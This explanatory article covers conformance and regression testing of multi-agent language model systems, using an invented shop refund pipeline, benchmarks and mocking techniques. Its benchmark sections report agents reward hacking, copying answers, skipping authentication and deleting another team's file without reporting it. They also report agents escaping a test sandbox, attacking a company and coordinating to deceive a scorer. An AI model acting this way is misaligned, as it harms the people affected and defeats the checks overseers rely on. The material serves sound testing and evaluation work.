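# Conformance and regression testing for the agents and prompts in multi-agent language model systems

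## Agents, prompts, and what conformance and regression tests are

Conformance testing and regression testing are long-established ways of checking software. A conformance test compares a program with a written list of what it must do. A regression test compares a new version of a program with an earlier, accepted version. Many companies now build products from language models that follow instructions in ordinary English, often with several models working in sequence. Developers can apply both kinds of test to each model and its instructions.

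### The parts of an agent system

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model together with its prompt, its tools and the code that runs it in a loop. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists nearly the same parts (model, tools, instructions) and describes the loop, in which the code calls the model repeatedly until the model answers without requesting a tool, an error occurs, or the run reaches a maximum number of turns. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the surrounding code together, since the model never acts without that code.

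The prompt is the text that tells the model what to do. The prompts inside agents are what Liang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts Are Programs Too!*, call prompt programs, which a developer writes in advance and software later runs on varying inputs. The paper distinguishes these from one-off questions to a chatbot. In its example, a prompt program takes a meeting transcript and an attendee's name and returns that person's tasks and deadlines.

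To look up an order or move money, a model must produce a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies its arguments. Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* explains that the developer's own code then runs the function and returns the result to the model. In the weather example in OpenAI's *Function calling*, the code returns a temperature of 25 degrees, and the model then writes a sentence about the weather in Paris. Because a tool call is data, a tester can check it with a few lines of code.

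A trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results in one run. OpenAI's *Tracing* describes a 97-second session in which a main agent delegated work to two others. The session's trace contains 11 groups of model output and 10 tool calls, each listed under the agent responsible. Testers need this record because an agent's last message can be false. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the database may not contain a reservation. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) call the trace a trajectory and argue in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that many failures are visible only there.

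Several agents form a pipeline when the output of one becomes the input of another.

### A refund pipeline

Suppose an online shop handles customers' messages with four agents. A router reads each message and decides where to send it. For a refund request, an order checker looks up the order and reports what the customer bought and paid. A refund agent decides whether its rules allow a refund and, if they do, issues it through a tool. A reply writer then tells the customer what happened.

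The refund agent has three rules:

1. Verify the customer's identity before any refund.
2. Pass every refund above $200 to a person.
3. Return a fixed JSON record. (JSON is a text format with named fields that code can read. This record always has the same four fields: order number, decision, amount and reason.)

The shop is an invented example of a common design. OpenAI's guide includes a triage agent that hands customers to an order agent with a refund tool. OpenAI advises developers to have a person oversee large refunds until they are more confident in the agent. A sample test from Anthropic for a support agent requires an identity check, a refund of at most $100 and a confirmation message.

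The possible failures are realistic too. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a small benchmark of recorded agent failures, including one in which the agent took the size of a refund from the order's ID number. The reply writer can do damage without handling any money. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (Dingler, 2026) describes how Air Canada's support chatbot made up a refund policy and a tribunal held the airline to it.

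### The prompt as program source

In the simplest build of this pipeline, the refund agent's rules exist only as sentences in its prompt, so editing the sentence about $200 changes the agent's behaviour just as editing a line of code would. Dingler therefore wants prompts kept in version control, with an owner and a change history, and cites a case from May 2025 where this was missing. One unreviewed change to the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok put politically charged content into thousands of unrelated conversations. xAI responded by publishing its prompts and requiring review of every change. Tests of prompts are still rare, making up around 1% of the tests that Hasan, Li and colleagues examined in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (2025).

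Unlike source code, which is kept in a separate document from the requirements it meets, a prompt is both the requirements and the implementation, as Liang and colleagues observe. Suppose an employee of the shop mistypes the $200 limit as $2,000 in the refund agent's prompt. The mistake changes the requirement and the implementation together, so a test derived from the new prompt will pass. The shop can catch the error only if it has recorded the $200 limit somewhere else.

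The other difference is that a prompt's effect depends on the model that reads it. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that takes a sentence and a word and asks for only the word's part-of-speech tag. The model gpt-oss mostly returned the bare tag, but the older gpt-3.5 often put "Output:" in front of it, which could break a program expecting only a tag. Even gpt-oss sometimes added an explanation. The paper attributes this to an ambiguity in the prompt, since "Return only the part of speech tag" can mean "the tag, and not the full name of the part of speech", which would allow an explanation. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but two very good models can still read an ambiguous sentence differently.

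Experience does not seem to make the effect predictable either. Liang and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, and even those who had written dozens of prompts struggled to predict reliably what a model would do with the next one. The sample was small and recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, though the developers came from large companies, startups and universities.

Dingler treats the model's identity, its settings for generating text, and everything that determines its input as part of the prompt artifact. Changing any of these creates a new version. By this standard, the shop has a new refund agent when it switches models, even if the prompt's wording stays the same.

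### Conformance and regression

*Overview of Conformance Testing* (1999), from the US standards agency NIST, defines conformance testing as checking whether an implementation meets the requirements of a standard or specification. It adds that conformance testing is impossible without stated requirements. This condition is hard to meet for agents, many of which have no description other than a prompt. Research has not helped much with this problem. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sorted the contributions of 355 papers by stage of development and found that testing had the largest share and requirements the smallest.

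The *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the basic syllabus of ISTQB, an international body that certifies software testers, describes regression testing as confirming that a change has done no harm. The harm may appear in the component that changed, in another component or in a connected system, so an edit to the order checker can cause a regression in the refund agent. The syllabus distinguishes this from confirmation testing, which checks whether a fix worked. If the refund agent skips an identity check and a developer edits its prompt, rerunning the same conversation can confirm the fix but doesn't show what else the edit changed.

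A conformance test checks an agent against a written list, and a regression test checks it against an earlier version, so either can fail while the other passes. The table shows what can happen when the shop replaces an accepted version of the refund agent with a new one.

| | Has not regressed | Has regressed |
|---|---|---|
| **Meets the specification** | The new prompt is shorter. The agent follows all three rules and treats customers as before. | The accepted version refunded the delivery fee along with the goods. The new version refunds only the goods. None of the three rules covers delivery fees. |
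| **Breaks the specification** | Both versions skip the identity check when a customer writes from the email address on the order. | The accepted version returned a bare JSON record. The new version puts a friendly sentence in front of it, and the code that reads the record fails. |

A team that only compares new versions with old ones will never find the skipped identity check, because both versions skip it. A person has to decide whether refunds should include the missing delivery fee. If they should, the shop should add a rule, and a conformance test can then catch refunds that omit the fee.

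Dingler would object to separating conformance and regression tests this sharply, because the paper holds that without a lasting specification a regression is "undefined", not just hard to measure. This seems too strong, since the delivery fee disappeared whether or not anyone had written a rule about it, and a customer would notice. But Dingler is right that a difference between two versions does not by itself show that anything got worse. Two versions of the reply writer will rarely produce the same wording, and most of the differences will be harmless.

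So a regression test needs some criterion for which differences count. Whatever applies the criterion is usually called an oracle. It may be a rule in code, a person, or a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's output. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a workable approach in which a team keeps a frozen set of tests, reruns it whenever the model, the prompt or the underlying documents change, and applies the same oracles to the new outputs as to the old. The team is looking for broken constraints, such as a new factual error or a weakened refusal, and lets the wording vary, so it needs much less than a full specification.

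### Unit, integration and end-to-end tests

Tests also differ in how much of the system they run. A unit test, which ISTQB calls a component test, runs one component in isolation. For the refund agent, it might supply a made-up order and a customer who has not proved their identity, then check that the trace contains no refund call. An integration test runs connected components and checks what passes between them, for example whether the refund agent used the amount the order checker found. An end-to-end test follows a request through the whole pipeline, from the customer's message to the final reply and the money in the account. Each can serve as a conformance test or a regression test.

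*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026), by a team from BMW and Amazon Web Services, describes current agent testing as concentrated at the user's end of this range and sets out methods for testing the parts. Such methods are useful because, if a genuine customer asks for $40 back and receives it, a test that looks only at the result will pass even when the refund agent never checked who was asking. The tool *AgenTest* (2026) looks for such violations. In simulated customer-service tasks, it found agents breaking 89 distinct business rules with one underlying model and 121 with another. Authorization and confirmation failures kept recurring, and task completion alone did not reveal them.

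### Testing and evaluation

Testing checks whether a component does what someone required of it, while evaluation measures how good the component is. Hasan and colleagues make this distinction for agents, and NIST made a similar one in 1999, insisting that conformity assessment is not a way to judge whether one product is better than another. For example, a test could check whether a refund agent verified identity before paying, while an evaluation could compare how well two models handle angry customers and produce a score or a ranking.

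Usage in the industry is looser. Anthropic calls both activities "evals" and separates them by purpose. Its capability evals measure what an agent can do well and should start with a low pass rate, to leave room for improvement. Its regression evals are regression tests. They check that the agent still handles what it used to handle, and they should pass nearly every time.

The same behaviour can fail a conformance test and still do well in an evaluation. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a simulated booking task and failed the task as written, although its solution was better for the customer. A refund agent that immediately pays $230 to an obviously deserving customer might do well in an evaluation of customer satisfaction, but it has broken the $200 rule. The conformance test should therefore fail, though the shop can change the rule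 if it prefers the outcome.

### Why agents are harder to test than ordinary code

Testers of agents can't rely on three assumptions that usually hold for ordinary software: the same input gives the same output, each input has one correct output, and the program stays the same until someone on the team changes it.

Agents' outputs vary between runs. Chawla and Koul point out that hosted models do not reproduce their outputs exactly even at the setting meant to remove randomness, that tools read data that has since changed, and that retries alter how many times a step runs. In ordinary software, a single failed case is enough to report a regression. *CASPER* (2026), a method for choosing which regression tests to run, starts from an earlier argument by Ma and colleagues that this convention does not suit language models. If the refund agent fails one run, the new version may have a fault,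 or it may fail occasionally, just as often as the old version did. Only repeated runs can show which is true.

Often more than one answer is correct. Code can check the refund agent's record field by field, but there are many acceptable ways to tell a customer that a refund is on its way. Huo and colleagues note that acceptability can also depend on the reader, since a product manager and a technical lead may need different answers to the same question. A test of the reply writer has to accept any reasonable wording but reject a message that promises a refund the refund agent denied.

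The underlying model can also change without notice. Hasan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented home assistant that turns on the lights when its user says it is too dark to read. After a model update, the assistant instead sometimes asks whether the user would like a lamp on. The developers had edited nothing, so their change history did not show that they needed to rerun the tests.

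## Why a leaderboard score does not enforce expected behaviour

When a company releases a new language model, it usually publishes the model's scores on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common method of grading. A leaderboard ranks models or agents by such scores. If the online shop moves its refund agent to a model with a higher score, the agent may still follow its rules less well than before. The score averages results on tasks that someone else wrote, graded mostly on how each task ended. It also comes from a whole system that differs from the shop's, and a low score does not stop the shop from releasing anything.

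### What an average hides

Suppose a customer-service benchmark has 500 tasks, 20 of which involve refunds large enough to require a person's approval. Agent A never asks for approval, so it fails all 20 but loses only four points out of 100. It can still rank above Agent B, which always asks, by passing more of the other tasks.

| | Ordinary tasks passed (of 480) | Over-limit refunds passed (of 20) | Score |
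|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 450 | 0 | 90% |
| Agent B | 420 | 20 | 88% |

An average also gives every failure the same weight. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire branch of a project. Both count as one failed task. The paper also cites agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount, an error that most benchmarks penalise no more than any other.

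Some benchmarks use a stricter measure. On τ-bench (tau-bench), which the company Sierra developed to test customer-service agents on simulated customers, the usual measure is pass^k. It estimates the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all of k independent attempts, then averages this over the tasks. If an agent has made n attempts at a task and c of them passed, the estimate for that task is

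C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For example, if an agent passes 9 attempts out of 10, there are 252 possible groups of five attempts, and 126 of them contain no failure. Its pass^5 is therefore 50%, although its ordinary pass rate is 90%.

This is a better guide for a shop, because each customer gets only one attempt and the shop needs nearly all of those attempts to go well. But pass^k is still an average over tasks. If Agent A handles its 450 ordinary tasks correctly every time, its pass^5 is also 90%. The measure penalises inconsistent success, but an agent that always breaks the refund rule still loses only four points.

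### Outcome and procedure

Even the four-point loss depends on the grader detecting the breach. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, gives each run a reward of 1 or 0 by comparing the final state of the database, and what the agent told the customer, with answers that people wrote in advance. A refund agent that skips the identity check for a genuine customer therefore loses no reward.

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, tried to measure how often a good outcome conceals a broken rule. Their tool, AgentPex, extends the approach of PromptPex from single prompts to whole traces. It needs only the agent's prompt, the descriptions of its tools and the messages from a run. A language model first reads the prompt and tool descriptions and writes four lists:

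- output rules, which limit what the agent may tell the user (for example, no subjective comments);
- transition rules, which govern the order of steps (for example, verify identity before changing an account);
- forbidden sequences of tool calls;
- argument rules, which limit the values that the agent may put in a tool call.

The model may extract only rules that the source states outright, and it must return an empty list if there are none. For the airline agent in τ²-bench, it extracted 68 output rules and 36 transition rules. AgentPex also uses the customer's request to predict a plan (the tool calls that the agent should make) and the state in which the task should end.

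Seven evaluators then examine the trace. Each is a judge model with its own scoring instructions. Four of them check the lists of rules, two check the predicted plan and final state, and one checks that the agent took the values in its tool calls from the conversation and did not make them up. A judge draws up a checklist, looks for evidence in the trace, sorts breaches by severity and gives a score from 0 to 100. AgentPex weights the evaluators at 3, 2 or 1, with 3 for those it treats as critical, and combines their scores with a cap:

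final score = the weighted average of all scores, or the lowest critical score if that is lower

The output rules and the predicted plan are always critical, and the final state becomes critical when the agent gets the outcome wrong. An agent that scores 40 on output rules therefore can't finish above 40 overall. This fixes part of the problem with averages, but the evaluator for transition rules, which cover identity checks, is not critical. A trace that scored 0 there and 100 everywhere else would still finish above 80.

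One airline trace shows how the two kinds of grading differ. A customer with seven reservations suspects that she booked some by mistake. The agent finds the clashing flights and cancels the two she chooses. τ²-bench gives the trace a perfect reward, but AgentPex gives it 85. AgentPex flags four minor faults of style, such as a remark that her itinerary "now makes more sense", and four messages that combined text for the customer with a tool call, which the prompt forbids. It also flags the agent for not looking up the reservations again after the cancellations. That second lookup came from the predicted plan, so skipping it is weaker evidence of disobedience than breaking a rule in the prompt.

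### The 424 traces

Sharma and colleagues ran AgentPex on 424 traces from agents doing airline, retail and telecom tasks. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and the traces were chosen so that about 35% would be successes. GPT-5 mini extracted the rules and judged the traces. Of the 58 Claude traces with a perfect reward, 48 (83%) broke at least one procedural rule.

Many of these breaches were minor. By far the most common was putting text and a tool call in the same message, which happened in 128 of Claude's 140 traces and probably accounts for much of the 83%. Few customers would notice it. In 11 other instances, the agent did arithmetic in its reply when the prompt required a calculator tool. In the paper's example, it correctly added $248 and $259 to get $507.

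The most worrying breach was rarer, and it came from the model with the best score for following transition rules.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with a perfect τ²-bench reward | 41.4% | 37.5% | 38.6% |
| AgentPex final score | 57.6 | 62.6 | 62.9 |
| Transition rules score | 59.2 | 63.7 | 80.6 |
| Text and tool call in one message | 449 | 29 | 0 |
| Required authentication skipped | 0 | 0 | 7 |

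A team choosing by reward would see little difference between the three models, and a team choosing by AgentPex's final score would pick o4-mini by a small margin. Only the count for the individual rule shows that o4-mini sometimes changed accounts without checking the customer's identity. Sharma and colleagues suggest avoiding o4-mini where authentication is critical.

Human annotators checked only a small part of the judge's work. They reviewed 15 of its evaluations of output rules, all from telecom tasks, and found no false alarms among the 13 that reported a breach. With so few cases, the true rate of false alarms could still be around 20%. The other two evaluations reported no breach, which is too few to show how many breaches the judge misses. This check did not cover the transition rules. Annotators also compared ten extracted rules with the prompts, and ten passages of the prompts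 with the extracted rules. Nine of the ten matched in each comparison. The agents' models date from 2024 and early 2025. Current models may well follow such rules more closely, so the 83% is a poor guide to a pipeline built today.

Checks on procedure can't replace checks on outcome either. When Sharma and colleagues used the output-rule score to predict which traces had failed, it ranked a failed trace below a successful one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some errors are visible only in the database, not in the conversation. Running both kinds of check is affordable, though, since AgentPex checked each trace with about nine model calls, for roughly two cents.

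Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave in practice, and that a success by a risky route may not survive a small change in circumstances. This is their answer to the "a win is a win" argument, which holds that procedure doesn't matter if the customer gets the right result. Their answer is more convincing for some rules than for others. A shop might reasonably drop a rule that the agent must use a calculator, because a correct sum without one does no harm. Skipping an identity check does harm when an impostor writes in.

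### Faults in the graders

Outcome grading needs a correct answer key and a grader that no agent can satisfy by accident. τ-bench has had trouble with both. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reported that an agent that did nothing passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%). In some tasks, the customer asks for something the airline's policy forbids, so the agent should refuse. The grader compared the database with the expected one, and it passed both an agent that refused and one that did nothing because both left the database unchanged.

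The shop could easily make the same mistake. If a test checks only that the refund agent paid nothing to an unverified customer, an agent that had crashed would also pass.

τ²-bench contains a partial remedy. Its composite score counts how many of the expected actions the agent took, and whether the conversation satisfied certain statements in plain English. An idle agent should lose marks on both wherever a task includes them. But the reward of 1 or 0 still depends on the database and on what the agent told the customer, so a task that requires nothing except an unchanged database would still have the old fault.

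The original airline tasks also fail agents that behaved correctly. Kirgis and colleagues studied runs by 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had database or grading errors. In the remaining nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy did not allow, so an agent could fail by following the policy.

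When Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 tasks, average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some increase was almost inevitable, because their search began with tasks that nearly every agent failed. Their instructions to the judge models also excluded any run that the benchmark had marked as a pass, so the search could not have found the do-nothing fault. The judge models flagged too many tasks, and the human reviewers agreed with only 23 of the 35 flags from GPT-5. An Amazon team that reviewed the tasks separately agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of the 50, so careful reviewers can disagree about whether a task is faulty.

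Agents can also exploit a weak grader through reward hacking, which means satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. In one form, which NIST calls solution contamination, an agent uses information it would not have in the situation the test imitates. Kirgis and colleagues describe web-browsing agents that found a benchmark's answers on a public site and copied them. On SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, some agents read a later version of the project that already contained the fix. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a much more serious case from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had also been exchanging messages about how to deceive the automatic scorer.

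Human reviewers and judge models can both miss reward hacking. To address this, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in a benchmark of command-line tasks so that code can reliably detect when an agent takes one.

### Other people's tasks and systems

Even with a perfect grader, a benchmark score depends on which customers and rules the benchmark includes. Of the 25 sound airline tasks, 13 instruct the simulated customer to press the agent to break the policy. Kirgis and colleagues used a judge model to count how often each agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. A business whose customers argue more than the simulated ones would do much worse with GPT-4 Turbo than the model's score suggests. No public benchmark tests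 the shop's own $200 limit, either.

The tasks may also omit qualities that a team cares about. A METR study cited by Kirgis and colleagues found that project maintainers would reject nearly half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass.

A score also depends on the particular combination of model, prompt, tools and surrounding code that was tested. Kirgis and colleagues mention an analysis by the research group Epoch AI in which changes to the surrounding code improved results on SWE-bench by as much as 20%. In another case, researchers raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing software packages. The shop's refund agent has its own prompt and tools, so its results could be better or worse than the published ones.

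The shop could avoid this by benchmarking its own pipeline end to end, but it could not tell from one score which agent to fix. If each of the four agents does its part correctly 97% of the time, and their failures are independent, the pipeline succeeds about 88.5% of the time. The success rate would be about the same if three agents were perfect and the refund agent failed in roughly one case out of nine.

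### Differences in behaviour among current models

Current models still differ widely in how often they break the rules. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and averages each model's cheating rate over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal gives rates for several others, including 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

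Faisal describes a scenario in which an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A benchmark that checked only free space would have counted this as a success.

A ranking by ability doesn't measure whether a model behaves as expected, and the maker's name is a poor guide to it. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% and its Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The order also changes with the kind of misbehaviour. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

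The figures are rough, with a confidence interval for Opus 5.5 that runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Its advantage over Grok 4.7 is clear, but its advantage over Gemini 4 Neon is uncertain. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, used a judge model to look for prohibited actions in its own tests, and it treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. Some of this behaviour occurs even when the model has recognised the rule. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in cybersecurity exercises but still carried them out. So the shop can't rely on a clear sentence about identity checks in the refund agent's prompt and has to look at what the agent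 does.

Gray Swan's tracker is also a leaderboard, so it can't do that for the shop. The 0.8% it reports for GPT-6.2 Astra is an average over its own scenarios, none of which involves the shop's refund agent.

### From benchmark to regression test

Benchmarks still help the shop choose a model. With little effort, it can use them to cut a long list to two or three candidates, and some of them measure qualities that matter for refunds. τ-bench gives its agents a policy document to follow, and pass^k measures whether they succeed repeatedly. A high rate of cheating on Gray Swan's test is a good reason to choose a different model.

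Better benchmarks would help too. Kirgis and colleagues want evaluators to examine the traces as well, because even rigorous designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find, though some people argue that better benchmarks are enough. Examining the traces seems right for a shop with money at stake. The shop also knows which rules it cares about, which gives it an advantage over the designers of a public benchmark.

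The shop can therefore build its own benchmark. It might write 500 tasks that resemble its customers' requests, keep them unchanged, and run every new version of the refund agent on them. It should keep the tasks private, as Gray Swan does with its own, to keep them out of models' training data. Code can search each trace for the identity check and the handover to a person, steps that an outcome grader might miss.

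The shop also needs a separate threshold for each important rule. It could require the new version to pass about as many of the 480 ordinary tasks as the accepted version did, and to pass all 20 over-limit refunds. Agent A would fail the second requirement with 0 out of 20, despite its 90% average.

A threshold has no effect on releases without a gate, which is a rule that blocks a release when its tests miss the threshold. Leaderboards have no gate, so Gray Swan's list includes a model that cheats in half its runs alongside one that almost never cheats. Once the shop adds a gate, its private benchmark works as a regression test. The requirement for the 20 over-limit refunds is also a conformance test, because it comes from a written rule.

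Someone has to keep the frozen tasks consistent with the current policy. If the shop raises its limit to $300, a $250 refund no longer needs a person's approval, and the old test would block an agent that handled it correctly. The test would then have the same fault as the airline tasks whose answer keys contradicted the policy.

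## Choosing the component to test and isolating it

The shop's private benchmark runs the refund agent's prompt, model, tools and surrounding code together, so a failed task doesn't show which of them caused the failure. To find out, the shop has to run one part for real and control the rest. Most developers who test agents this way test the parts that are easiest to control, which rarely include the prompt.

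### What developers test now

Hasan and colleagues studied this by reading tests. In June 2025 they searched GitHub and selected 39 frameworks for building agents, then found 439 applications built with them. From about 127,000 tests in these projects, they sampled 377 from the frameworks and 382 from the applications. They recorded which component each test examined and which techniques it used, and identified ten techniques in total.

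| Technique | Frameworks | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a result with an expected value | 81.5% | 72.9% |
| Run one test on many inputs | 28.7% | 26.1% |
| Check that bad input causes the right error | 27.4% | 22.9% |
| Replace a component with a mock or similar stand-in | 23.9% | 20.5% |
| Check that the output contains a certain item | 15.9% | 21.6% |
| Check that the code called a mock as expected | 14.5% | 10.0% |
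| Compare the output with a saved copy | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Check that a value lies within a range | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| Fix the model's randomness setting | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Grade the output with DeepEval, a tool that uses a judge model | 0.0% | 1.1% |

A test can use several techniques, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Only the techniques in the last two rows are new to agents, and hardly anyone uses them.

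Tests of tools and similar resources made up 29.7% of the framework tests and 39.2% of the application tests. Tests of the model-driven part that plans the agent's actions made up about 5% of each, and tests of prompts about 1%. According to the paper's summary, tools and workflows take over 70% of testing effort, but the detailed figures are 65% for frameworks and 75.6% for applications, and these totals also include tests of logs, outputs, time limits and security controls.

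Ten of the 439 applications held about 70% of all application tests, and the sample kept roughly those proportions, so the figures for applications mostly reflect those ten projects.

The surrounding code isn't well tested either, even though it gets a large share of the tests. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined the code in ten large agent systems that depends on the model's output. On average, the developers' tests ran only 44% of its lines and detected 34% of the faults that the researchers deliberately introduced. The researchers' test generator found 122 bugs in these systems, 88 of them previously unknown.

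Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined which kinds of tests 157 popular open-source agents had. Of these projects, 87.3% had conventional software tests and 60.5% had tests related to security or safety, such as checking that a browsing agent stays off forbidden sites. About half had evaluations, benchmarks or something similar. Only eight (5.1%) tested against prompt injection or other adversarial input.

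Dai and colleagues conclude that tests of boundary violations and multi-step tool failures remain rare. Their evidence is strongest for adversarial tests, which were missing from 97.8% of projects where text from a web page or file could influence a later action. Security tests in general were fairly common, though the study recorded only that they existed, not whether they worked.

### Why prompts get so few tests

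Hasan and colleagues call the lack of prompt tests a blind spot, because an unannounced model update can break a prompt. They also give reasons a sensible developer might avoid such tests. Developers prefer to test components whose inputs they can control and whose results they can easily interpret. Grading with a judge model is slow and roughly doubles the text models must process. They cite a price of nearly $79 per 1,000 evaluations for one powerful judge.

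Cost explains less of the lack of prompt testing than it seems to. At that price, the shop could grade 200 runs of its refund agent for about $16, and ordinary code can check most of its rules without a judge, for example by finding a missing identity check in a trace. Framework developers have a better reason for skipping these tests, because they probably have few prompts of their own. But application developers tested theirs just as rarely, which looks more like neglect than cost-saving when the product pays out money.

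The true figure is probably higher than 1%, however. Hasan and colleagues counted only Python tests in files whose names begin with "test_", so they would have missed a list of sample questions and expected answers for a separate evaluation program. They also assigned each test to one component, so a test that runs a whole agent and checks its tool call could count as a test of the tool, even though it exercises the prompt too. Test functions also vary in size, and one may cover a single case or 500.

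Public repositories also omit companies' private work, which may include most of their prompt evaluations. Dai and colleagues mention that they also could not see hosted services and deployment settings. These studies are good evidence about what open-source developers put in their test files, but much weaker evidence about how companies test commercial agents.

### The isolation procedure

Kohl and colleagues adapted a standard procedure from software engineering, which works as follows:

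1. Record a trace. Each user message and the agent's response produce one trace, with a timed entry for every model call, tool call and use of memory. A shared conversation number links the traces from one conversation.
2. Replace the components that are not under test with mocks. A mock accepts the same requests as the real component but returns replies that the developer chose in advance.
3. Write assertions about the trace. An assertion is a statement that stops the test with an error if it is false, such as "the agent called the refund tool with order number 1047".
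4. Run the tests in the build system, the software that assembles and checks each new version. A failed assertion then blocks the release.

They applied it to an agent that helps drivers with their cars. In one test, a customer gives a new phone number and asks the agent to update the account. The assertions check that the agent looked up the customer and then called the update tool with the new number. They don't depend on the wording of the reply, so a tester can translate the customer's message into German or Chinese and leave the assertions unchanged.

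Another test needed a conversation that was already under way. A mocked model greeted the driver, requested a scan of the vehicle and reported that everything was fine. The real model then took over, and the driver asked to get winter tyres on the following Monday. The test checked that the agent listed the available appointments and booked the right one.

A second agent diagnoses faults in cloud systems. Setting up a broken system for every test would be slow, so the developers imitated one by mocking the tools' replies. They could then check whether the agent found the scripted cause, and whether it studied the system's design before reading the error logs.

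There is little evidence that this improves agents. Kohl and colleagues describe their evaluation as qualitative, and report easier debugging and cheaper tests without counting the faults found or hours saved. Their only measurement is code coverage, with the tests running 96% of the 136 statements in the driver agent's code. Code coverage shows little about how well the prompt was tested, because tests can run every line of code without checking any instruction in the prompt.

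### Mocking the model or mocking everything else

A test with a mocked model covers only the code around the model, because the mock returns the same reply whatever the prompt contains. Red Hat's *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026) gives the example of an updated agent that passes all such tests and then runs a web search whenever a customer says "Hello".

The winter-tyre test mixes both kinds of check. One assertion checks that the agent scanned the vehicle, but the script had already requested the scan, so that assertion could fail only because of the code. The assertions about the appointment test the real model and its prompt.

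For the refund agent, a developer might script a mocked model to request a $230 refund immediately, then assert that no payment goes out. If the $200 limit exists only in the prompt, the payment will go through and the test will fail. If the developer adds the limit to the refund tool's code, the test will pass, even if someone deletes the entire prompt.

Similar tests can check what the code does when the model requests the same refund twice or puts a friendly sentence in front of the JSON record. A real model might do these things once in a thousand runs, but a mock can do them every time.

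Testing the prompt requires the real model with its production settings. The developer mocks the order checker to return a $230 order and the identity check to confirm the customer. A mocked refund tool records requests without moving money. These mocks need the same names and descriptions as the real tools, because the model uses them to choose what to do. The test asserts that the agent checked the customer's identity, passed the case to a person, never requested a refund, and returned a record with the four required fields. A second case, in which the identity check fails, tests whether the agent stops there.

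The mocked refund tool should accept any amount. If it enforced the $200 limit as the real tool now does, a test that checked only payments would pass even when the agent ignored its instructions. The shop wants protection from both the agent's instructions and the tool's limit, so it has to test them separately.

| Component under test | Runs for real | Mocked | Example of a fault the test can find |
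|---|---|---|---|
| Refund tool | The tool's code | Model, payment service | The tool pays more than $200 |
| Surrounding code | The loop and the code that reads replies | Model, tools | A repeated request causes two payments |
| Refund agent's prompt | Prompt and model | Tools, order checker, router | The agent skips the identity check |

The shop should probably start with the refund agent, since it is the only agent that can move money. A mistake by the router usually just sends a customer to the wrong place. The shop should test the limit in the refund tool before the prompt, because testing the limit takes little work and protects against the largest losses.

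### Recorded replies

Developers can also record replies from a real run instead of writing them by hand. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* describes a tool that saves a session to a file and replays it in milliseconds without calling a model. The payments company Block records its agents' exchanges with real tools. According to Block's *Testing Pyramid for AI Agents*, fully mocked tools hide real behaviour and live ones make tests unstable.

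Replaying a recording of a model's replies can't test a new prompt, because the model gave those replies to the old one. Any other mocked model has the same limitation. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, doesn't guarantee that a hosted model will give the same replies again, and treats running the same prompt a month later as a new experiment.

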